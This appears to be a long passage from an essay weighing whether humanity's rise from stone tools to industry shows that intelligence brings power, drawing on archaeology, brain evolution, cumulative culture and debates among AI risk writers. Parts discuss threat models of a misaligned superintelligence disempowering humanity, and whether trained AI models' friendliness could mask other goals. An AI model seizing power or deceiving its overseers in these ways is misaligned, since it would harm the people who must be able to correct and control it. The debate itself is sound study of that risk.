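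A prediction can be testable without specifying how the outcome will come about. The prediction that Stockfish will win doesn't specify its moves, but an afternoon of losses would be strong evidence against it. Nobody can run the same kind of test with a superintelligence in advance. Barnett and colleagues reasonably ask instead that a theory about future systems also predict something about earlier ones. They expect AI systems to pass through a long intermediate range of capability. Microsoft is their example of something in that range, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world.

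Systems in that middle range provide a test. If Yudkowsky is right about routes, more capable systems should increasingly win from worse positions, sometimes by methods that experts had not listed. If large advantages in ability regularly failed to make up for modest shortages of resources, that would be evidence against him. The accusation would then be fair if a supporter replied that only a still smarter system would show the effect.

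### Chimpanzees did not design us

Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He also notes that human control over other species has limits, and that people can dispute whether intelligence best explains it. A single uneducated human with no tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

He gives more weight to a difference in who shapes the stronger party. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI systems. People choose the training methods, decide what the systems may connect to and can test them before release. If chimpanzees had bred humans over many generations, keeping the helpful ones, they might have ended up in a different position.

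Carlsmith does not find this fully reassuring, because having some control over a process does not mean having enough. He finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering", and still thinks that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. However, he treats the comparison with chimpanzees only as background, and bases his risk estimates on a separate argument with six premises, covering incentives, the difficulty of controlling such systems and the chance of correcting mistakes. In 2021 he put the overall risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent.

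### Being able to and wanting to

MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be motivated to disempower humanity, and that it would be able to. Humanity's rise is evidence for the second claim. Even if it proved that intelligence brings power, it would not show what a machine would do with that power.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves distinguish skill at steering from the choice of destination. In another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they observe that arriving at a supermarket is a success for a driver who wanted groceries and a failure for one trying to reach a hospital. They connect ability to danger by arguing that money, resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. The chess engine Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates them. AI Frontiers makes the same point with orangutans. Most people wish them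 well, but people still destroy their forests because they want the land.

The orangutan example shows that a powerful species can do great harm without malice. But people's wants came from evolution, and an AI system's come from training, so Barnett and colleagues want evidence from the systems that exist. They write that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They compare suspicion of a well-behaved model to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies is planning to poison the office. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the models repeatedly until they said friendly things, so the friendliness reveals little about what is going on inside. That is a fair reason to discount what a model says about itself, but a weaker reason to discount how models behave when people give them new tools and unfamiliar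 tasks.

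## The first case: from stone tools to cities

Humanity's rise, which Yudkowsky's essay covers in a few paragraphs, took more than three million years. Almost all the gain in power came at the end, long after brains had stopped growing. This timing matters for the premise that intelligence made the difference.

### Three million years of tools

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya and are about 3.3 million years old. Their makers struck large, sharp flakes from stones, probably to get at food. Science News' *Hominids may have been cutting-edge tool makers 2.6 million years ago* notes that some researchers doubt the find. Without it, the record starts 2.9 million years ago at Nyayanga, also in Kenya, with the first Oldowan tools, which are simple flakes knocked off a stone held in the hand. Toolmaking probably began earlier than either date, since archaeologists rarely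 find the first examples of anything. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, extrapolated from the ages of known sites that it began about 3.9 million years ago.

Handaxes, long cutting tools flaked on both faces, appeared about 1.76 million years ago. They mark the start of the Acheulean period, which lasted well over a million years.

Fire is harder to date, partly because hominins used it long before they could control it. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) examined small animal bones from a South African cave, most of them left in barn owl pellets. Burnt bone glows under blue light when viewed through a red filter. All 32 white and grey bones from one layer glowed, and an infrared test also indicated that every one was burnt. The layer is between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old.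 Wildfires don't burn deep inside caves, so someone probably carried the fire in. Marin-Monfort and colleagues think that early humans took fire from natural blazes and kept it going until it died out. The earliest good evidence of control comes from Israel, where people returned to the same hearths about 780,000 years ago. The evidence from many other early sites is doubtful. At Chesowanja in Kenya, for instance, a natural fire could have baked the lumps of clay found among the tools, according to *The discovery of fire by humans*.

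The table gives the main stages. Each percentage covers the time from the start of that stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Began (years ago) | Share of time since first tools | Share of time since first *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone flakes | 3,300,000 | 46.7% | – |
| Handaxes | 1,760,000 | 29.7% | – |
| Control of fire | 780,000 | 14.5% | – |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 7.3% | 80% |
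| Lasting spread out of Africa | 60,000 | 1.5% | 16% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Industry | 250 | 0.008% | 0.08% |

The last four dates are round figures. *Homo erectus*, an earlier species, had reached Eurasia by about 1.8 million years ago, and some groups of *Homo sapiens* left Africa before 60,000 years ago without lasting success. The first large settlements date from about 9,000 years ago, between farming and writing. None of these details changes the proportions much. Farming began after more than 99.6 per cent of the time since the first tools had passed, and 96 per cent of the time since our own species appeared.

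Toolmaking changed very little for much of the early period. At Namorotukunan in Kenya, toolmakers were producing the same kind of Oldowan flakes 2.44 million years ago as 2.75 million years ago, although the climate and landscape had changed. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (2025) treats this continuity as a sign that the tools worked well. But it also means that the tools showed no clear improvement for 310,000 years, slightly longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. By contrast, fire technology developed so quickly in recent millennia that *Burn Selection* (2026) uses a logarithmic scale for its timeline.

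### A larger brain and a different hand

Brains grew a good deal over the same period. These are typical volumes, and individuals vary widely.

| | Brain volume (cm³) | Neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 390 | about 28 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* (over 3 million years ago) | 450 | about 30 |
| *Homo habilis* (about 2 million years ago) | 610 | about 40 |
| *Homo erectus* (from about 1.9 million years ago) | 950 | about 60 |
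| Neanderthal | 1,450 | about 90 |
| Modern human | 1,350 | 86 |

Researchers have counted the neurons in modern human brains. The chimpanzee figure is an estimate, and the figures for extinct species assume that their brains had about as many neurons per cubic centimetre as ours, 64 million. Among living primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain size, but nobody can check from fossils whether this was true of extinct species.

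Our brains are three times as large as those of *Australopithecus* and about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's. The record supports the argument in that a moderate increase in brain size came before a rise in power that no other animal has matched. But a larger brain does not guarantee such a rise, since Neanderthals also had large brains and died out about 40,000 years ago.

Hands, teeth and jaws changed as well as the brain. Chimpanzees lack the separate muscle that lets a person press hard with the tip of the thumb. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago, probably from *Homo erectus*, has a small projection that steadies the middle of the hand when it grips a heavy tool. Key describes experiments in which people with stronger grips used stone flakes more efficiently. He thinks that better tools favoured the people whose hands could use them, and that those hands in turn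 made better tools possible. Teeth and jaws shrank, perhaps because people who cut up their food no longer had to chew so hard.

This makes it hard to credit intelligence alone, even for the earliest steps. Up to fifteen hominin species lived at some point during the Oldowan, and the teeth found with the tools at Nyayanga belong to *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed relative with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. If *Paranthropus* made those tools, it shared the early technology and still went extinct.

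### Modern brains with little power

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, considers the delay a serious problem for the argument. In *Better without AI*, he writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased their power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution rather than any rise in innate intelligence. He gives the same explanation for the industrial revolution.

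Population figures support him for most of that time. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago. That is about as many as there are chimpanzees today, and our species had already existed for some 230,000 years. The population has since grown more than ten-thousandfold, to over eight billion, while the brain has not grown.

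Chapman's claim is too strong, though, for the period just before farming. By then hunter-gatherers had crossed open sea to Australia and lived on every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees had never left Africa. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, although a changing climate may also have contributed.

The climate, and not only brains, probably held people back, since farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. But *Homo sapiens* also lived through a warm period about 125,000 years ago and did not take up farming, presumably because people then lacked the knowledge, or a large enough population, to do so.

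Chapman's passage appears in the discussion under a forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. The post makes much the same point as Carlsmith's comparison of chimpanzees with mice. It points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, yet leopards quite often kill them. It concludes that humans crossed some qualitative divide, and that it is an open question whether machines will cross another.

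The replies disagree about what the divide was. One commenter thinks it was the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, and another suggests shelter and stored food. Several choose the accumulation of knowledge, the explanation the anthropologist Joseph Henrich also favours. Someone asks why, if humans are so clever, they took over 100,000 years to work out how plants grow. He adds that people would laugh at anyone who said an AI that slow had human-level intelligence. Another commenter answers that hunter-gatherers were far more skilled than he supposes, and had long depended on methods of preparing food that they learned from one another.

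Another reply is that the cleverer side may not always win. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel will beat a rational opponent, whose best move is then to swerve, so the simpler strategy wins. This is a real possibility in a stand-off where both sides can do each other serious harm, but chimpanzees cannot threaten us in that way.

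The delay weakens the claim that a good brain with nothing else soon becomes powerful. It is less reassuring about AI, because a machine would not have to wait for people to invent farming and writing. It would start with knowledge that took them 300,000 years to accumulate. Two commenters make points about this that are probably both right. One says that language models have already been trained on far more text than anyone could read, and the other replies that the same program trained in 1950, without the internet, might have achieved very little.

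Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers whether the accumulation of knowledge was a gain that can happen only once. A thousand individuals who share 1 per cent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who share nothing. But if the hundred million also learn to share 1 per cent, a thousand perfect sharers might not catch up with them. This would mean that most of the benefit comes from being able to share at all. Yudkowsky then asks why, if people had crossed that threshold long before, printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did. As with the air conditioner of 1517, though, the later gains came from accumulated knowledge rather than better brains.

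### What growing brains reveal

Yudkowsky's case for the brain itself starts from its cost. He takes the human brain to be about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, a little more than the figures above, and thinks that most of the difference in ability comes from better organisation, or improved algorithms. If size alone had been enough, he argues, evolution would have got there sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. The inference then has five steps:

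1. A human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which the body could spend on something else, such as fighting disease.
2. Natural selection tends to balance these uses, so that a little more energy improves an animal's chances of leaving descendants by about the same amount wherever it goes.
3. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the energy. If further thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink. A household whose rooms are already bright enough buys efficient bulbs and spends less on lighting.
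4. Hominin brains became better organised, but they grew.
5. So the improvements must have made extra brain tissue more valuable than before.

Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When light becomes cheaper, for example, people find so many new uses for it that they spend more on lighting. In Yudkowsky's view, the pattern shows that larger brains made hominins substantially better at thinking and that better thinkers left more descendants.

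The inference applies only to brains whose design was improving as they grew, and Yudkowsky says it reveals very little about the returns to a larger brain of the same design. But it counts against the view that each step up in intelligence needs many times more hardware than the last, because human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times the size of an australopithecine's, even after millions of years of other improvements.

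He makes a second argument from the rate at which useful mutations spread. If a mutation raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction $s$, in a population of $N$, then approximately

$$\text{chance of spreading to everyone} = 2s, \qquad \text{time to do so} = \frac{2\ln N}{s}\ \text{generations}$$

A mutation with a 3 per cent reproductive advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a whole population of 500,000, and needs about 875 generations to do so, or some 22,000 years at 25 years each. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises tenfold. So if each improvement to the brain had helped hominins much less than the one before, brain evolution would have more or less stopped. Yudkowsky adds that rival species would have had time to catch up, much as millions of species are poisonous and none has a monopoly on good poisons.

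The weak point of both arguments is that selection rewards descendants, and thinking can help an individual have descendants without helping it control the physical world. Yudkowsky allows for this in the case of sexual selection. If everyone wants the cleverest mate, being slightly cleverer brings a disproportionate reward. The same could apply to social life in general, and the anthropologist Robin Dunbar has argued that primate brains grew mainly to cope with larger groups. An ape that has to outwit other apes needs a better brain every time theirs improve. Brains could then keep growing for a million years without that growth indicating how much they would help with metalworking or physics.

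Selection for brain size also seems to have ended before farming, writing and industry appeared. Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, and some people with unusually large heads were born without killing their mothers. Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong pressure for bigger brains in very recent evolution.

### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay about how abruptly AI would transform the world, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the sudden human rise reflects a change in what evolution was selecting for. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so people would see very powerful AI before overwhelmingly powerful AI. The human rise looks like a counterexample to this gradual pattern, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our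 power.

Christiano replies that evolution was hardly selecting for the ability to develop technology, because science and toolmaking matter little to a chimpanzee's success. Passing on knowledge can benefit a group enormously over many generations, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at accumulating culture but that selection did not favour. Once culture gave individuals an advantage, progress was rapid. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they should find such changes as they go, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

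When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay online in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not been selecting humans to build nuclear power plants either. It selected them for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. He argued that since only a limited number of genetic changes separate us from chimpanzees, some fairly small change of design must open up many domains at once, and that AI developers might come across one too. He agreed that the curve of progress should look somewhat different when people aim for generality, but accused Christiano of assuming by default that progress is smooth, without explaining the human case.

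Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, had already split the argument into two questions. He gave a probability of 50 per cent that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 per cent that people will keep finding and using all the simple, powerful changes to AI systems. He stressed that both numbers were very rough.

For the first question he considered three explanations of why other species have so little culture. He gave 45 per cent to Christiano's, that evolution was not selecting for it, and 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex for them to acquire. The remaining 40 per cent went to the idea that culture is of little use to an animal without other abilities. Here he drew on experiments about copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the expected length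 of the chain, counting the first person, is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

If people copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it lasts for ten people on average, and at 95 per cent it lasts for twenty. So a small improvement in memory or attention can double how long knowledge survives. If this explains humanity's sudden rise, the suddenness came from how culture works, and the rise would still have been sudden if evolution had been aiming for culture.

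Ngo's doubts about the second question came from the history of AI. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a discouraging book about them. He also pointed out that developers train modern systems on easily measured tasks, rather than designing them in detail, and hope that the skills carry over, as they did with the language model GPT-3. Developers too may therefore miss an important ability because they were selecting for something else.

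Ngo nevertheless called Christiano's argument plausible, though far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very sudden change. This puzzled a commenter, who reasoned that if the argument requires a yes to both questions, its chance of being right is only 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent, which should leave 85 per cent for Yudkowsky. Ngo sensibly replied that he was by then examining a reply to a reply to one piece of evidence, and that it is easy to lose sight of most of what matters so deep in an argument. Another commenter thought Ngo had asked the wrong first question, since humans would not have evolved unless there had been simple changes. In this commenter's view, Christiano's argument depends on developers having the right target, even if they are no better at reaching it than evolution was.

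In reply, Ngo proposed a thought experiment that clarifies the disagreement. Suppose someone bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo thought Christiano would expect their progress to be much smoother than ours was. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump similar to ours. Nobody has run the experiment, and the fossil record can't replace it because it contains no lineage selected in that way.

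Quintin Pope draws a different lesson from the same history in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In almost every species, most of what an animal learns dies with it. Pope attributes the human jump to the removal of that obstacle, when people became able to pass on what they had learned. AI developers already keep what their systems learn and train new systems on what people have written, so on his account they have no similar obstacle left to remove. This is a reason to doubt that the same jump will happen again, though removing a different obstacle might cause one.

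All these writers are arguing mainly about pace. Christiano does not deny that a superintelligence would be powerful, but he rejects the claim that humanity's rise shows it would arrive with little warning.

### Three rates of growth

Hanson looks at growth rather than brains. In his long-run estimates, human population and output doubled roughly every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years once farming spread, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. The move to farming multiplied the growth rate by nearly 300, and the move to industry multiplied it by about 60. If a third transition were of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson has forecast a similar doubling time, between a month and a year, for an economy that runs on machine minds.

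Two transitions are a weak basis for predicting a third, and the figures for early populations are little better than informed guesses. But Hanson's account does match the timeline, since growth sped up with farming and again with industry without any change in brains. Farming and industry also made whole populations richer, and no single farmer or factory owner took over the world. Hanson therefore expects machine intelligence to speed up the economy as a whole rather than give one system the control that Yudkowsky expects.

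Yudkowsky objects that past growth did not include the most important ingredient, improvements to the mind itself. People could use the gains from farming and science to expand both, but they could not give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could improve all three, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours. The objection is reasonable, but if human growth never included such improvements, he cannot use the record since farming to show how large their returns would be.

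### Too early to call it a success

Klotz thinks that admirers of human intelligence flatter it by judging species on technology and control of the environment, which are what intelligence produces. He judges species by how long their lineages last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The survivors of the great mass extinctions tended to be small, unfussy about food or widely distributed, and studies of those events do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, but mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

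He adds that people took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. He thinks general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that uses it, and that even an AI with good goals could have the same problem.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair. They are a group of species, and no single one has lasted 450 million years. The comparable figure for humans would be the age of the primates, well over 50 million years. Humans are also not the first organisms to transform their surroundings dangerously. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz praises for filling the air with oxygen, probably poisoned much of the life around them by doing so.

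Klotz's caution about the timescale is sound, however. By his test, 300,000 years is far too short to show that general intelligence helps a species survive. He also accepts a fair objection to his reading of the mass extinctions, that no animal in them was clever enough to see an asteroid coming and deflect it. The argument from humanity's rise is for a different claim, that intelligence brings power, and Klotz assumes this when he worries about nuclear weapons.

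## What people lose when cut off from inherited knowledge

Many anthropologists attribute the late rise in human power to cumulative culture, the stock of knowledge and technique that each generation inherits, adds to and passes on. This explanation is the strongest rival to the view that intelligence made the difference. Some of the most vivid evidence for it comes from people with normal brains who lacked what their neighbours knew.

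### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

In August 1860 a large expedition left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, went ahead with William Wills, John King and Charles Gray from a depot at Cooper Creek, deep in the interior. They came close to the north coast in February 1861 and turned back with too little food. Gray died on the return journey. The other three reached the depot on the evening of 21 April and found that the men waiting for them had left that morning.

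The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave the three men fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose hard spore cases they ground into flour. The explorers learned to find and grind nardoo and ate a great deal of it, yet they grew weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha roasted the spore cases and mixed the flour with plenty of water, which reduces the harm, but the explorers seem to have skipped some of these steps. Burke and Wills died around the end of June, though historians still argue over how far vitamin deficiency, rather than starvation, killed them. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived in September.

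Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* that European explorers stranded in Australia or the Arctic often couldn't find food, travel or make clothes, even though other people had lived in those places for thousands of years.

The comparison is a little unfair to Burke's party, who were already exhausted and had about ten weeks to learn what the Yandruwandha had worked out over many generations, but that difference is more or less Henrich's point. Wills was an able surveyor, but this didn't help him see that a filling food was failing to nourish him. A cleverer man might have noticed sooner that his hosts prepared it differently, but he would still have had to learn the method from them.

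### Tasmania and the number of learners

One expedition can fail for many reasons, but Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, examined a separation that lasted about ten thousand years. People walked from Australia to Tasmania some 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea covered the land bridge and separated them from the mainland by 200 kilometres of water. When Europeans recorded the Tasmanians' tools, they found only about 24 kinds. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

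Henrich argues that the Tasmanians lost some tools and skills and never developed others. Seven thousand years ago, people at a site called Rocky Cape left one bone tool for every three stone ones. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and then bone tools disappeared from the record. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. The fish bones are weaker evidence because they may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, but Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on them.

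He also doesn't think the cold explains the simple toolkit. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lies ten degrees further south and has a similar maritime climate. Its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, yet they made bone-tipped arrows in a fourteen-step process that used seven tools. There were at least twice as many of them, and they stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

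Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, so he looks for the cause in how many people could learn from one another. His model works like this:

1. Each of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Copying is hard, so a typical copy falls short of the original by an amount $\alpha$.
3. Copies also vary, by an amount $\beta$. Through luck or experiment, a few learners end up better than the person they copied.
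4. The best of these becomes the person whom the next generation copies.

The average skill then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

and it rises only if

$$N > e^{\,\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, as it might be for a fairly simple tool, about 84 learners are enough to keep the skill improving. If $\alpha$ is eight times $\beta$, it takes nearly 1,700. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 adults learning any one craft, so the simple skill would go on improving there while the harder one decayed. This fits the fact that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

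The cleverness of the best individual enters the formula only through $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which depend on both the skill and the minds learning it. Because $N$ appears only as a logarithm, having ten times as many learners adds just 2.3$\beta$ to the gain per generation. A small improvement in copying can help as much as a large increase in group size.

### Doubts about Tasmania

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested the model under assumptions less favourable to it and found that it largely held up. But Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people in small societies mostly learn crafts from their parents, and seldom from the best craftsman around. In their simulations, the number of learners makes no difference to skill if everyone copies a parent, or if everyone copies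 whatever is most common.

Henrich had anticipated part of this. If people copy the best person only a fraction $p$ of the time, and their parents otherwise, his model multiplies the whole change by $p$. This slows the change without moving the threshold, but if $p$ is zero, there is no change, whatever the population size. The dispute is therefore about how often people seek out the best teacher, and field studies have produced conflicting results. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group which loses its best net-makers could practise more or accept worse nets.

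The critics' most damaging objection to Henrich's model concerns bone points. They say these are the only kind of artefact that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. The model predicts that people lose the hardest skills first, so on this evidence it fails in the case Henrich built it to explain.

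Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that some small populations kept up very complex technologies. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports his objection and notes that Henrich responded. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But Mark Collard later co-wrote the 2016 critique, which found that only two of the eight studies testing population size against at least one other possible cause showed that population mattered.

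Researchers also disagree about what "complex" means. Henrich calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead measures complexity by how much a thing's parts depend on one another, and finds a smaller effect of population size.

Results from laboratory groups are no clearer. In the paper-plane experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over the generations when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. Having more predecessors to learn from may have overloaded people's memories. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, an overview of such experiments, cites others in which larger or partly connected groups did better.

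Population size, then, is an unreliable guide to how much a society can make. But this gives little support to the view that individual brains explain power, because the other causes that Vaesen and colleagues suggest, such as specialised crafts and risky environments, are also features of a society and its surroundings. Nobody in the dispute proposes that Tasmanians had worse brains than their neighbours. Vaesen and colleagues also stress how much Tasmanians passed on through songs, dances and stories, which are another form of cumulative culture.

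### Small children and apes

If people depend this much on one another's knowledge, a talent for learning from others may be what sets the human mind apart. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, using 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but had learned little or no reading or counting.

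Every participant did the same sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as the experimenter moved it, comparing quantities, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social. In one, an adult demonstrated how to solve a puzzle that was simple but not obvious, and in another the participant had to follow someone's gaze. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task.

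| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The chimpanzees beat the children at using the stick and at adding quantities. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children start with special skills for learning what their group knows, and that most other human abilities develop from these. They expected that a child raised outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

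The match between children and chimpanzees is less striking given their ages. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains had years of growing to do. The experiment shows that children's lead on social tasks appears early, but it can't show how a grown human with no culture would compare with a grown chimpanzee on physical problems. The apes also had to interpret a human experimenter's gestures, which may have put them at a disadvantage, although they had grown up in close contact with people.

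The result also makes it harder to treat culture and intelligence as competing explanations of humanity's rise, because learning from a demonstration depends on the brain, and the chimpanzees did it badly.

### A wheel that improved by itself

To test whether culture is mostly a matter of clever people having ideas and the rest copying them, Maxime Derex and colleagues in Lille built a wheel with four spokes that rolls down a one-metre track. Each spoke carries a weight with twelve possible positions, so there are 20,736 possible wheels. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub, since closer weights make it easier to spin, and on its balance, since an off-centre balance can give it a better start.

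Seventy students took part in the basic version, in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Afterwards, the students took a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster.

On average, the first person in each chain finished with a wheel that travelled at 123.6 metres per hour, and the fifth with one that travelled at 145.7. The fastest possible wheel travelled at about 154. Scores on the test of how well people understood the wheel did not improve, averaging 4.6 at the start and 4.5 at the end.

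Another seventy students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels got no faster than the others'. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what people tried. Students who inherited a theory about keeping weights near the hub understood that effect better but understood the effect of balance less well.

Robert Boyd, one of the experimenters, said in *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) that intelligence matters for human adaptation but isn't enough. He said people in small villages devised kayaks and fishing weirs that are hard to understand even with modern science.

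Newer work has weakened the claim about understanding. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speeds rose again, but the written theories, which the researchers graded from 0 to 4, also improved from the first person in a chain to the fourth. Better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the ten-question test were related to neither wheel speed nor the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues think the test measured the wrong thing, since people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. They also describe a version run in Lyon, which found that technical reasoning matters for this kind of progress.

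The Lille experiment doesn't show that five people in a chain beat one persistent person, because nobody worked alone for 25 attempts. An engineer who knew the mechanics could also have calculated a good wheel before touching it. Trial and copying can replace understanding when trials take little time or effort and the goal stays fixed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that understanding matters when conditions change. People can prepare manioc, a root that is poisonous if badly prepared, by following steps they cannot explain, but someone who has to use a different plant or pot needs to know what the steps are for.

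### Why one clever mind might gain little

Several critics of the argument from humanity's rise use this evidence to argue that if groups gained power by accumulating knowledge, one very clever mind would not necessarily gain power.

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems. He wrote that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, and that brains are modules in this larger system. Feral children, who grow up without human company, never acquire normal language or behaviour, even after they return to society. He concluded that a superhuman brain in the modern world would do about as well as a smart modern person, and that only civilisation as a whole, over a long time, could produce something better.

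In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams quotes and partly agrees with Yudkowsky's account of intelligence reshaping the Earth. But he asks readers to imagine that aliens drop them alone in a jungle with no relevant knowledge. They might find food, but they could not design a kayak, let alone a rocket. He estimates that one person would need hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps millions, to work out what humanity now knows. Even the inventions we credit to geniuses are usually recombinations of existing ideas, as when Darwin combined Malthus's struggle for existence with the practice of selective breeding.

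He overstates one example when he says that Europeans who wrote in Roman numerals couldn't multiply or divide for 1,500 years. They could do both with counting boards. But the counting board is itself an inherited tool, so this correction doesn't refute his argument.

In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, Vinding objects to treating the brain as the master tool, because he considers it necessary but nowhere near sufficient. He points out that humans also have upright posture, vocal cords and precise hands, and that a competent head without limbs would not escape a lion. He sees thinking itself as a collection of tools, and compares intelligence to a country's GDP. GDP is informative and predicts a lot, but it sums up countless separate activities, and nobody expects it to explode when it reaches a certain level.

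Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and from banks, messaging and other means of working together. Grace argues that if human-level brainpower gets an individual only as far as it gets Alice, we should not expect a machine with the same brainpower to do much better alone.

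Grace argues that a machine twice as smart as anyone alive would not thereby get technology twice as good. One person adds almost nothing to humanity's stock of technology, and doubling that contribution would still add very little. The machine would get a somewhat larger share of what is already for sale. Big weapons projects have taken a hundred thousand people several years, so someone who expects one slightly superhuman mind to outdo them is confusing what an individual can do with what a society can do.

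She also argues that Bob can use society's knowledge because he is allowed to hold a job, own property and sign contracts. An AI may have none of these rights, and its owners may keep whatever it earns.

### Apes have groups too

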